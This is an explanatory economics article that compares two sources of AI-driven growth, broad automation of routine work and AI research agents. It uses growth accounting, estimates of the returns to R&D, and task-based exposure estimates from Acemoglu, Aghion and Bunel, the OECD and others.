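# Will AI's Economic Impact Come from Automating Routine Work or from Research Agents?

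## The two scenarios and the ways to measure their share of output

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. People who expect it disagree about what would cause the effect. Some expect it to come mainly from broad automation, in which AI systems and robots take over the routine work of offices, shops, warehouses and factories, and output rises because more work gets done. ("Routine" here means ordinary and recurring. Economists often use it more narrowly, for work that follows explicit rules.) Others expect it to come mainly from research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks largely by themselves. Few people work in research, but a new battery or algorithm can raise productivity in thousands of firms that didn't help invent it.

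AI can raise output by doing or assisting ordinary work (the production channel) and by speeding up discovery (the research channel). Both effects could be large, and each reinforces the other, so the dispute is about their relative size.

### Who expects what

The best-known picture of the research route is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for days or weeks. He writes that roughly one major advance a year, such as gene editing or genome sequencing, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of people make these advances, often years later than they could have, so he infers that more talent would find more of them. He guesses that AI could speed up biology tenfold,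 fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a similar emphasis. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he describes looking for "root node" problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, whose solutions open new branches of research. He told Fortune (2026) that he expects a "golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, with new medicines, materials and sources of energy.

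Sam Altman of OpenAI is more moderate. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he compares AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread into almost every corner of the economy. But he adds that AI's effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else".

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the opposite in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development), published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They think economic growth could reach ten times today's rate or more, and expect it to come from AI doing ordinary jobs at scale, with further gains from reinvestment and learning by doing as the economy expands. By their accounting, research has contributed only modestly to past growth. Firms also keep only part of the benefit of the research they pay for, so they have less reason to buy AI for it. And most research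 jobs involve so much besides abstract reasoning that an AI able to do all of one could probably already do most other jobs. On this view, several rounds of widespread automation would come well before a surge in discoveries.

Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI able to automate all of research, and used for nothing else, would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they deny that research would be the best use of such an AI. The same system could keep accounts, sell houses and run computer networks, and employers pay far more in total for work of that kind than for research. So even proof that research agents work extremely well would not settle whether AI's economic impact will come mainly from them or from automating routine work.

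Readers of the article objected that the executives were arguing that AI's economic effects could be enormous, wherever they came from, and had never tried to divide those effects between research and everything else. The executives' own words mostly support the objection. Amodei chose his topics for their potential to improve human lives directly, and he noted that the full list of uses includes robotics and manufacturing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he named research, manufacturing, supply chains and finance as sources of faster growth, and repeated his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Hassabis, in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, said that he had founded DeepMind with science and medicine in mind but that the uses were now "much broader". Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, pictured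 robots operating entire supply chains to build more robots.

Still, the three do emphasize research. Altman, the most moderate of them, comes closest to ranking the effects, and he puts science first. In his 2024 essay, Amodei does split one growth figure, a "dream scenario" of 20 percent a year for developing countries. He attributes half to better economic decisions made with AI's help and half to the spread of technologies that AI has accelerated, with no separate share for broad automation.

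In the phrase "a small set of research agents", "small" refers to the share of the economy's work that the agents do, not to the number of copies, which could be huge. Amodei supposes that the computers used to train a model could afterwards run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a conference at which they asked fellow economists to assume that such systems exist and work out the consequences. One of the contributors, Ben Jones, concluded that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than superhuman ability at a few, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption still limit the pace of innovation.

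### Productivity, growth and diminishing returns

Economists track the effects of technology largely through labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. A warehouse can move more pallets per hour by buying more forklifts per worker. This is an example of capital deepening, growth in the amount of machinery, buildings and software per worker. The warehouse can also find a better layout for its shelves and move more pallets with the same people and forklifts. Statisticians record that gain as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain. Because TFP is a residual, it includes the effects of better management, practice on the job and measurement error as well as research.

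A standard simplified model puts these together:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, A is TFP, K is capital and L is labor. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input changes by one percent. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity for labor in the United States at about 0.6. The equation implies that labor productivity grows at the rate of TFP growth plus 0.4 times the growth of capital per hour.

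Suppose AI doubled the supply of labor overnight while the stock of machines stayed fixed. Output would rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 52 percent. As firms built machines for the new workers to use, the gain would approach a full doubling and then stop. This would be a one-time rise in the level of output, whereas an increase in the growth rate, even of half a percentage point a year, would keep compounding. Broad automation produces lasting extra growth only if something keeps expanding, for instance if the economy keeps building more AI workers out of its own output, which is roughly what Erdil and Barnett expect.

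Research looks like the natural source of lasting growth because people can reuse an idea without wearing it out, but each further advance tends to take more research effort than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers times the productivity of each, and finds that productivity per researcher is falling in nearly every area it examines. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across US companies, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the same growth takes 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years earlier.

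For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate the strength of this effect at about 3.1. The number is an exponent:

growth rate of A = constant × research effort ÷ A^3.1

Each 1 percent rise in productivity requires about 3.1 percent more research effort to keep productivity growing at the same rate. By the time productivity has doubled, maintaining that rate takes about 8.6 times the original effort. The problem is much milder for chips. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, but chip density doubled some twenty times over those decades, which corresponds to an exponent near 0.2.

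The formula also gives the effect of a single large boost to research. Suppose TFP is growing by 1 percent a year when research effort suddenly doubles, then resumes growing at its old pace. TFP growth jumps to 2 percent, falls to about 1.4 percent after twenty years, and continues back toward 1 percent. Productivity ends up about 25 percent above its old path, with roughly half of that gain arriving in the first twenty years. A one-off increase in research therefore also changes only the level of productivity in the long run, but the change is slow enough to look like faster growth for a generation. Growth stays higher permanently only if research effort keeps growing faster than before.

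The estimate assumes that research accounts for all TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported but use the estimate anyway, as a concession. The estimate implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises output by about 0.3 percent (1 divided by 3.1), half the figure for labor.

That comparison raises both inputs by the same percentage, but the same number of AI workers would raise research labor by a much larger percentage than general labor. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so a batch of AI workers large enough to add 1 percent to the general workforce would add about 20 percent to the research workforce. In general work, the batch raises output by 0.6 percent. In research, it eventually raises output by more than 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, and by about 2 percent at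 the lower elasticity that Erdil and Barnett prefer, which is about a fifth of labor's. These figures overstate the benefit of research, since laboratories and computers would not increase along with the researchers and the full gain would take decades. Still, the first AI workers might well add the most to output in research, even if the bulk of AI labor ends up elsewhere.

### Four quantities that all go by the name of "share"

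People who argue about research's "share" may mean any of four quantities, and research can be very small by one measure and dominant by another.

The affected share is the fraction of an economy's tasks, weighted by pay or spending, that AI can do or assist. Research can make up only a small part of it, because the United States spends only about 3.5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) on research and development. The affected share doesn't measure how much of the affected work people actually hand to AI or how much they gain when they do.

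A share of growth is a fraction of one year's increase in output, and research can look much bigger by this measure. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 grows by 2 a year and spends 3.5 on research. If each year's research permanently adds 0.4 to output, research makes up 3.5 percent of spending and 20 percent of growth, which is close to the share of US labor productivity growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to it. The percentages differ because the first divides research spending by total output, while the second divides the output that research adds by the year's growth, which is only a fiftieth of total output. The 0.4 also recurs every year after the money is spent, so it repays the outlay in about nine years, before any discounting.

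Each channel's share of the rise in output is its part of the difference between output at a chosen date and what output would have been without AI. Which channel has the larger share can depend on the date. In one made-up case, automation adds 1 percent of the original output each year for ten years and then has nothing left to automate, while AI research raises the growth rate by half a percentage point indefinitely.

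| Years from the start | Gain from automation | Gain from research | Research's share of the rise in output | Research's share of that year's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.1% | 34% | about a third |
| 20 | 10% | 10.5% | 51% | all |
| 30 | 10% | 16.1% | 62% | all |

In this case, automation accounts for more of the gain over ten years, but research accounts for more over thirty. The two gains also multiply. After twenty years the combined rise is about 21.5 percent, and one percentage point of it arises only when both channels operate, so any rule for assigning that point is a convention.

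The share of AI revenue is the easiest of the four measures to observe, since it is based on what customers pay for. But it is a poor guide to the other three when people benefit without paying. The clearest case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that the company had released some 200 million predicted structures free of charge and that about three million researchers use them. Very little of what those structures eventually add to output will appear as AlphaFold sales. For this reason, Erdil and Barnett's prediction that most AI revenue will come from outside research is the safest part of their case, and it could prove right even if their prediction about growth proves wrong.

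Economists who agree to measure the share of growth can still disagree about whom to credit for it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute most of the historical growth in US TFP to improvements in the productivity of capital. In their account, the main benefit of automation comes from replacing slowly improving workers with rapidly improving machines. One could credit such a gain to the firm that installed the machine or to the engineers who improved it.

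## What growth accounting says about research and capital

Economists use growth accounting to divide past growth among its immediate causes. They measure how fast each input grew, weight that growth by the input's share of total costs, and subtract the total from the growth of output. The remainder is total factor productivity (TFP). The official US accounts divide growth in output per hour among capital deepening, TFP and changes in labor composition, meaning the age, education and sex of the workforce. Composition matters because an hour of work by an experienced or well-educated person usually produces more.

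The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual release *Total Factor Productivity* (2024) reports that labor productivity in private businesses outside farming grew by 2.0 percent a year between 1987 and 2022. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, TFP 0.8 and labor composition 0.3. Including 2023 lowers the growth rate to 1.9 percent a year.

Growth accounting has no separate term for research. Researchers' wages and the cost of their equipment are among the inputs, and anything their discoveries add beyond that is part of TFP. Calculating research's share requires separate estimates, which Erdil and Barnett used in their article for Epoch AI.

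### How research comes to a fifth of growth

Their calculation runs as follows:

1. From 1988 to 2022, US labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year and TFP by about 0.8.
2. Research that private firms paid for contributed about 0.2 points of the 0.8, by the Bureau's estimate.
3. Public research accounted for about a quarter of TFP growth, according to Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. That is another 0.2 points.
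4. Together they make 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labor productivity growth (0.4 ÷ 1.9 = 21 percent).

Erdil and Barnett credit about half of labor productivity growth to capital deepening, and much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure for private research is incomplete. The Bureau's 0.2 covers only spillovers, which are benefits to others that earn the inventor nothing. A drug company that invents a treatment earns a direct return by selling it, but if a competitor studies the product and develops a better one, that benefit is a spillover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that productivity statistics already count the labor and capital that firms use in research, and that the value of those inputs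 should roughly equal what the firms earn from the results. The direct return therefore appears under capital, where the Bureau credits research with 0.1 of the 0.9 points. Including it brings the contribution of private research to 0.3 points and that of all research to 0.5, or about a quarter of labor productivity growth.

The 0.2 points also depend partly on an assumed rate of return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its economists multiply the yearly increase in the stock of private research by a return of 30 percent, which they chose after reviewing many studies, and divide the result by output. At that return, a contribution of 0.2 points implies that the stock grew each year by about 0.67 percent of output. If the true spillover return were 60 percent, the same increase would contribute 0.4 points.

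The estimate for public research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens, who classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies and picked out those that economic conditions were unlikely to have prompted. They then followed TFP for 15 years after each change. More money for nondefense research raised TFP slowly, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. After subtracting the effect of roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built over the same years, they estimated an elasticity of about 0.11. This means that a 1 percent increase in the government's stock of research raises TFP by about 0.11 percent if the increase comes from nondefense work. The result relies on the space race, and its statistical significance becomes marginal without the late 1950s and early 1960s. They found no clear effect of defense research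 in either direction and counted it as zero.

By November 2024, Fieldhouse and Mertens had lowered the share of TFP growth they credit to public research from a quarter, which matched Erdil and Barnett's figure, to a fifth. This makes almost no difference, because their latest version still puts the contribution at 0.19 percentage points a year for 1990 to 2021. A bigger worry is how much depends on a single paper. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that public research earns a spillover return of 140 to 210 percent, while in 2012 the Bureau's own economists, with much thinner evidence, assumed 10 percent. At the Bureau's rate, public research would contribute far less than 0.2 points.

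Neither source counts what American firms learn from research in Germany, Japan or China, which lowers the estimate. A government discovery that leads to a private invention may be counted twice, which would raise it, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges this problem. The estimate leaves about 0.4 points of TFP growth unexplained. Management and learning by doing could plausibly explain some of it, but these accounts don't measure either. If Jones and Tonetti are right that most past TFP growth came from improvements in machines, some of the unexplained growth may well come from research that the estimates missed.

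Newer data give similar results. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), private research contributed an average of 0.2 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth between 1987 and 2024 through spillovers, and 0.1 points through capital. In 2024, each contribution was 0.3 points, but labor productivity grew by 3.0 percent, so private research's share of that growth was only moderately above its long-run average.

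### The investment that follows a discovery

A more basic objection is that some of the half of growth credited to capital also depends on research. Companies bought billions of dollars' worth of computers because researchers had made computers worth buying, but growth accounting counts the resulting gain as capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics concedes in its technical note that when technical progress makes better capital possible, the method attributes the whole effect to the investment.

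The standard growth model offers a simple correction. When TFP rises, each machine produces more, so firms buy machines until capital has grown in proportion to output. If capital's share is 0.4 and labor's is 0.6, long-run growth in output per hour (g) is then:

g = TFP growth + 0.4 × g, so g = TFP growth ÷ 0.6

Each percentage point of growth in total factor productivity brings another two thirds of a point through capital deepening. Including this effect raises research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.67 points, or about 35 percent of the 1.9 points.

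The formula fits the American record fairly well. TFP and labor composition together contributed 1.1 points, and 1.1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.83, close to actual US growth. On this reading, investment mostly followed from TFP and labor composition, and explains little growth on its own.

| What counts as research's contribution | Points a year | Share of labor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Private spillovers and public research | 0.4 | 21% |
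| The same, plus firms' direct returns | 0.5 | 26% |
| Private spillovers and public research, plus the investment they induce | 0.67 | 35% |
| The same, plus firms' direct returns | 0.83 | 44% |
| All TFP growth, plus the investment it induces | 1.33 | 70% |

The last row is close to an upper limit, since it includes every improvement in management and every lesson from practice as a gain from research. The lower rows are the better guide to how much poorer the US would be if research had stopped in 1987. But people had to give up consumption to fund the induced investment, so those rows overstate the benefit of research net of costs.

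Counting induced investment makes research more important to past growth, but doesn't raise its importance relative to broad automation. Firms would also build machines for AI workers in ordinary jobs, so the gain from extra labor grows by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.6, and the ratio between labor's elasticity and research's is unchanged.

### What a dollar of research returns

Erdil and Barnett also point to US spending. By their figures, capital deepening accounts for 50 percent of labor productivity growth and private research for 10 percent. The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research. Both ratios are five to one, which suggests that a dollar spent on capital adds about as much growth as a dollar spent on research.

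This is weaker support than it looks. The 10 percent is the Bureau's spillover figure, in other words the benefit that goes to firms other than the one paying. A company choosing between a machine and a research project has no reason to weigh it, so it can't explain what companies spend. And once direct returns move from capital to research, private research contributes 0.3 points on $1 trillion, and other capital 0.8 points on $5 trillion. Research then yields nearly twice as much growth per dollar. (The comparison is rough, since it sets recent spending against 35 years of growth.)

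Economists who estimate the return to society as a whole usually find much larger numbers. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research budget, and from then on it reaches every level of income a year late. The benefit of each dollar is therefore:

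(growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research spending as a share of GDP

With growth of 1.8 percent, research spending of 2.7 percent of GDP and a discount rate of, say, 5 percent, a dollar of research returns about $13. The implied rate of return is 67 percent a year.

That baseline assumes that research causes all growth in income per person, which Erdil and Barnett deny. Putting their figure of 0.4 points into the same formula gives a benefit of about $3 per dollar, which is still a very good investment. Jones and Summers adjust the return down for slow adoption, the cost of new equipment and learning by doing, and up for better health, unmeasured improvements in products and benefits to other countries. They conclude that the returns are enormous if formal research drives most productivity gains, and "merely large" if a much broader set of activities does.

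How can something so valuable account for only a fifth or a quarter of growth? Mostly because the country adds so little to its stock of research each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an earlier study of US firms by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, which put the full social return on private research at 55 percent. If the research stock grows each year by 0.67 percent of output, a 55 percent return yields about 0.37 points of growth, against the 0.3 above. High social returns and a modest share of past growth are therefore compatible, and evidence for the first does not refute the second. (Fieldhouse and Mertens' own figure for private research, 56 percent, gives less independent support than it seems to, because they derive it from Jones and Summers' 67.)

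Barnett replies to critics that his claim is about research as an activity, and that technological progress is much broader. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools, and the many people who build, install and adapt inventions. He asks whether automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating all other labor. This is a fair question, and it answers the objection that he undervalues technology, but the result depends on what counts as research. A factory engineer who finds a faster way to run a machine may never appear in research statistics. If an AI system found the same improvement, one could reasonably call it a research agent or an ordinary worker, and that label would determine whether the gain was attributed to automating research or to automating other work.

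### Why past averages can't settle the effect of a large increase

The share of growth attributed to research in these accounts depends on how strongly output responds to research and how fast research grew. Erdil and Barnett's preferred elasticity for research is about 0.12, a fifth of labor's. US firms' stock of research grew by 4.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Multiplying the two gives 0.56 percentage points of growth a year, in line with the totals above.

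Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten. With an elasticity of 0.12, output would eventually rise by about 32 percent, before any induced investment. Crediting all TFP growth to research raises the elasticity to 0.3, and output would then double. Research could therefore dominate growth for a decade or two even if the elasticity stayed at Erdil and Barnett's estimate. Its historical share of growth would have been small because nobody had ever increased research that fast.

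Some evidence for the higher elasticity doesn't depend on crediting research with everything. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a study of 16 advanced economies by Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, who estimated an elasticity of 0.13 for business research and 0.17 for public research, or 0.30 combined. The Bureau's economists were reluctant to accept the public figure based on one study, so a range of 0.12 to 0.3 seems reasonable.

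These estimates may not hold for a tenfold increase in research, because they come from much smaller changes. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens) models what would happen if Congress fully funded the research increases it authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act, a large program by ordinary standards. Productivity would rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. Ten times as many researchers might duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same laboratories, and then the average return would overstate the gain. Jones and Summers say that their headline figures are averages and that the return on additional research could differ.

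The historical share could also understate how much AI research will contribute to growth. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response to the Epoch article on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the share as a "maybe weak" starting point. It argues that research rewards ability unusually well, so a much more capable researcher may be vastly more productive than an average one. The historical data show the effect of adding more researchers of the usual kind, and include no case in which the ability of all researchers rose suddenly at once. The labor elasticity of 0.6 has a similar weakness, because it also comes from an economy in which people did the work.

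### What firms can keep

The accounts are more useful for the narrower question of where companies will want to use AI. A firm decides whether to buy a machine or hire a worker based on what it can earn from doing so. By the Bureau's rounded figures, private research adds 0.1 points through direct returns and 0.2 through spillovers, so the firms that pay for it keep roughly a third of the benefit. A project worth $300 to society may therefore be worth only $100 to the firm, which will turn it down if it costs $120.

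Erdil and Barnett expect companies to send most AI systems into other work for this reason, and it is a good one. But if AI cuts the project's cost to $90, the firm goes ahead, even though it still captures only a third of the value. Cheap research agents could therefore expand research a great deal without anyone solving the spillover problem. Some firms may even do too much research. Jones and Summers note that companies also invest in new ideas to take business from rivals, which is profitable for those companies but worth less to everyone else.

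Spillovers also make research's share of AI's benefits larger than its share of AI spending. Suppose firms spend a tenth of their AI budgets on research and earn the same return on the last dollar spent on research as on the last dollar spent on ordinary work. Suppose also that society gets three times the firm's return from research but only the firm's own return from ordinary work. If these last-dollar returns applied to the whole budget, research would provide 25 percent of the total benefit from 10 percent of the spending. To provide half the benefit, it would need a quarter of the spending, which is far above research's present share of the economy but well short of a majority.

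The threefold ratio may not apply to the research firms would choose. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in view, receives 34 cents of each federal nondefense research dollar and 6 cents of each private research dollar. They suggest this is one reason public research appears to have larger spillovers. Companies that buy research agents will probably use most of them to develop and improve products, so governments and universities would have to pay for much of the basic research.

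## Task-based estimates of the output that automation reaches

Growth accounting breaks down past growth. To forecast what AI will add through the production channel, economists usually start from a list of tasks. Most use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks workers perform in each occupation. They judge which tasks AI can do or assist and weight those tasks by pay to get the affected share, which most of the literature calls "exposure". They then multiply this share by the fraction of that work on which firms would find AI worth using, and by the cost that AI saves there, to get the expected rise in TFP.

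Hulten's theorem is the reason for multiplying. Take an economy that spends 100 on all its work, 5 of it on bookkeeping:

1. AI lowers the cost of keeping the books by 20 percent, which frees labor and equipment worth 1.
2. In competitive markets, firms pay for labor and equipment roughly what these add to output, so the freed inputs can produce other things worth about 1.
3. Output rises by 1 percent with no extra inputs. That is a 1 percent rise in TFP, and it equals bookkeeping's share of spending (5 percent) times the saving (20 percent).
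4. Adding up the same product for every task gives the gain for the whole economy.

When automation cuts the cost of a task by a given small percentage, the gain in output depends only on how much the task cost to begin with. Automating skilled work therefore raises output more than automating unskilled work only to the extent that skilled work costs more.

### Acemoglu's two thirds of a percent

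The best-known application is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He puts the affected share at about 20 percent and expects AI to be profitable on 23 percent of that work within ten years, so it reaches 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. On those tasks it saves 27 percent of labor costs. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of their total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent:

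0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP ends up 0.66 percent higher after a decade. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the rate at which US TFP has grown since the late 1980s. (Some authors quote 0.71 percent, which is the result if labor's share is 57 percent.)

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the 27 percent is an average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, and he calls such tasks easy to learn. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, explains that an easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as in preparing a tax return. Diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate is hard, because the right answer depends on context and nobody may know for years whether it was right. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard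 tasks, so he lowers the total to about 0.55 percent. The total would fall by about that much if, for example, a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that this was still his estimate.

### Which input drives the gap

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

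0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Their estimated gain is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, which would nearly double recent US TFP growth. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both groups of inputs. The last column below shows the effect of changing one input at a time in Acemoglu's calculation.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
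|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Fraction profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

On a logarithmic scale, the affected share accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap, and it is the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's choices. Their 60 percent comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study gives no share of GDP and assume that the GDP share would be similar. The task-based studies they cite put the share near 20 percent.

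Aghion and Bunel have the better case on the fraction of tasks that are profitable to automate. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated how many computer vision tasks US firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. By keeping it at 23 percent for a decade, Acemoglu effectively assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues project that the fraction would reach about 50 percent after ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year. These figures are weak evidence about language models, because computer vision has different costs.

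Acemoglu's estimate of savings differs from Aghion and Bunel's mainly because of one experiment, in which programmers finished a coding exercise 56 percent faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu left it out because he considered the exercise too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it and also used a later, higher figure for customer service.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when they use the lowest and highest values of every input. They also make historical comparisons, which need no list of tasks. AI would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 points if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. These historical figures can't be used to check the task formula, because they measure labor productivity, which includes the effect of new machinery, and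 because they include the effects of any inventions that the computer and the electric motor made possible.

### Why the same ratings give 20 percent or 40

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates an affected share twice as large as Acemoglu's from the same data. Both estimates use ratings from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). *GPTs are GPTs* sorted tasks into five classes by how much of each task AI could complete at high quality: none, under 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all. For convenience, it also scored the classes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

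In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) says that Acemoglu read the scores as percentages. According to Arnon, Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it and took a score of 0.5 to mean exactly half, so he left out the whole class in which AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. Arnon includes that class at a weight of 70 percent, raises the weight of the next class from 75 to 95 percent, and gets 40 percent of GDP. Adding the tasks that AI could do less than half of would raise the figure to 48 percent. Arnon's reading follows the original definitions, so 40 percent is the better figure from these ratings. Using 40 percent in Acemoglu's formula would double the gain to about 1.3 percent.

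Arnon initially keeps the 23 percent, which means AI eventually affects just under 10 percent of today's GDP. He expects this share to reach 15 percent over two decades, as automation becomes profitable on more tasks and the affected industries grow faster than others. He also expects the labor saving to rise from 25 to 40 percent. He bases the timing on how quickly workplaces adopted personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. He projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth will climb from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in the early 2030s and then fade. In this projection, AI raises TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Once firms use AI wherever it is profitable, TFP growth stays a little under 0.04 points a year above its old rate, because the industries that gained most from AI also had faster TFP growth to begin with and by then make up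 more of the economy.

### The OECD's industry estimates and the forecasts of 2026

In *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) applied the formula industry by industry. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over a decade, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth once investment has responded.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reports larger totals than Acemoglu partly because it treats equipment differently. It assumes that a worker who finishes a task sooner also frees a desk and a computer, so it counts the whole 30 percent gain as total factor productivity. Acemoglu applies the saving only to labor, and his labor share of 53.5 percent cuts the result nearly in half. This choice matters about as much as the choice between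 20 and 40 percent exposure. The OECD paper's assumption seems fair for a growing office that could use the desk, but too generous for one that leaves it empty.

Calculating by industry also lets economists account for the Baumol effect. If AI makes software cheap but does nothing for haircuts, people spend a larger share of their income on haircuts, and average productivity growth moves toward that of the slow industries. The 2024 paper found that this could noticeably reduce the gains if workers couldn't change industries and customers bought little more of whatever became cheaper.

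Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) revised the estimate upward in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, using projections for 65 US industries. They project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with a small Baumol effect if workers and capital can move freely or customers switch fairly easily. A longer abstract, in the program of the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session, gives gains of about 0.1 points in farming, fishing and mining and up to 3 points in information technology, finance and professional services. The abstract describes these gains as cumulative, but they would have to be annual to produce the total. If they are annual, the most affected services, about a quarter of the US economy, would supply about 0.75 of the 0.9 points.

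Other forecasts from 2026 still vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office projected in February that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. *AI Economics* (2026), an online comparison, compares Acemoglu's figure with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year that Anthropic based on records of how people use its Claude models. The two estimates use roughly similar figures for how many tasks AI affects, but Anthropic's includes much larger time savings on each task. Scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which the MIT Stone Center has added to its calculator, range from 0.12 to 2.1 points.

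### How researchers measure exposure

Eloundou and colleagues also rated tasks on a second scale that many later studies use. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) tabulates this average for 923 occupations. The score measures what is technically feasible and doesn't predict whether anyone will lose a job or even use AI.

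The two scales rank computing and office work differently. On the halved-time scale, AI could help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90 percent in office and administrative support. On the scale that Arnon uses, which rates how much of each task AI could complete, the figures are 63 percent for computing and mathematics, 76 percent for office and administrative support, and 31 percent for scientists. On these ratings, routine office work is more than twice as exposed as science, so the formula favors routine work even before the size of the two workforces is included.

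In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory proposed an alternative called observed exposure. A task counts only if the halved-time ratings mark it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the minimum at about 100 queries in the sample. The measure gives full weight to uses in which Claude does the task by itself and half weight to uses in which it assists a person.

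Observed exposure is much lower than the ratings. It is 33 percent in computing and mathematics, and zero for about 30 percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders. Authorizing drug refills is rated fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check may keep a task out of observed use long after a model can do it.

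Observed exposure is roughly the product of two terms in the formula, the affected share and its diffusion. In computing, observed exposure is 33 percent and the affected share is 94 percent, which implies diffusion of about 35 percent in late 2025. That is already above the 23 percent that Acemoglu expected as an average within ten years. But programmers were among the first to adopt AI, and a task counts toward observed exposure once people use Claude for it often enough, even if most of the work is still done without AI.

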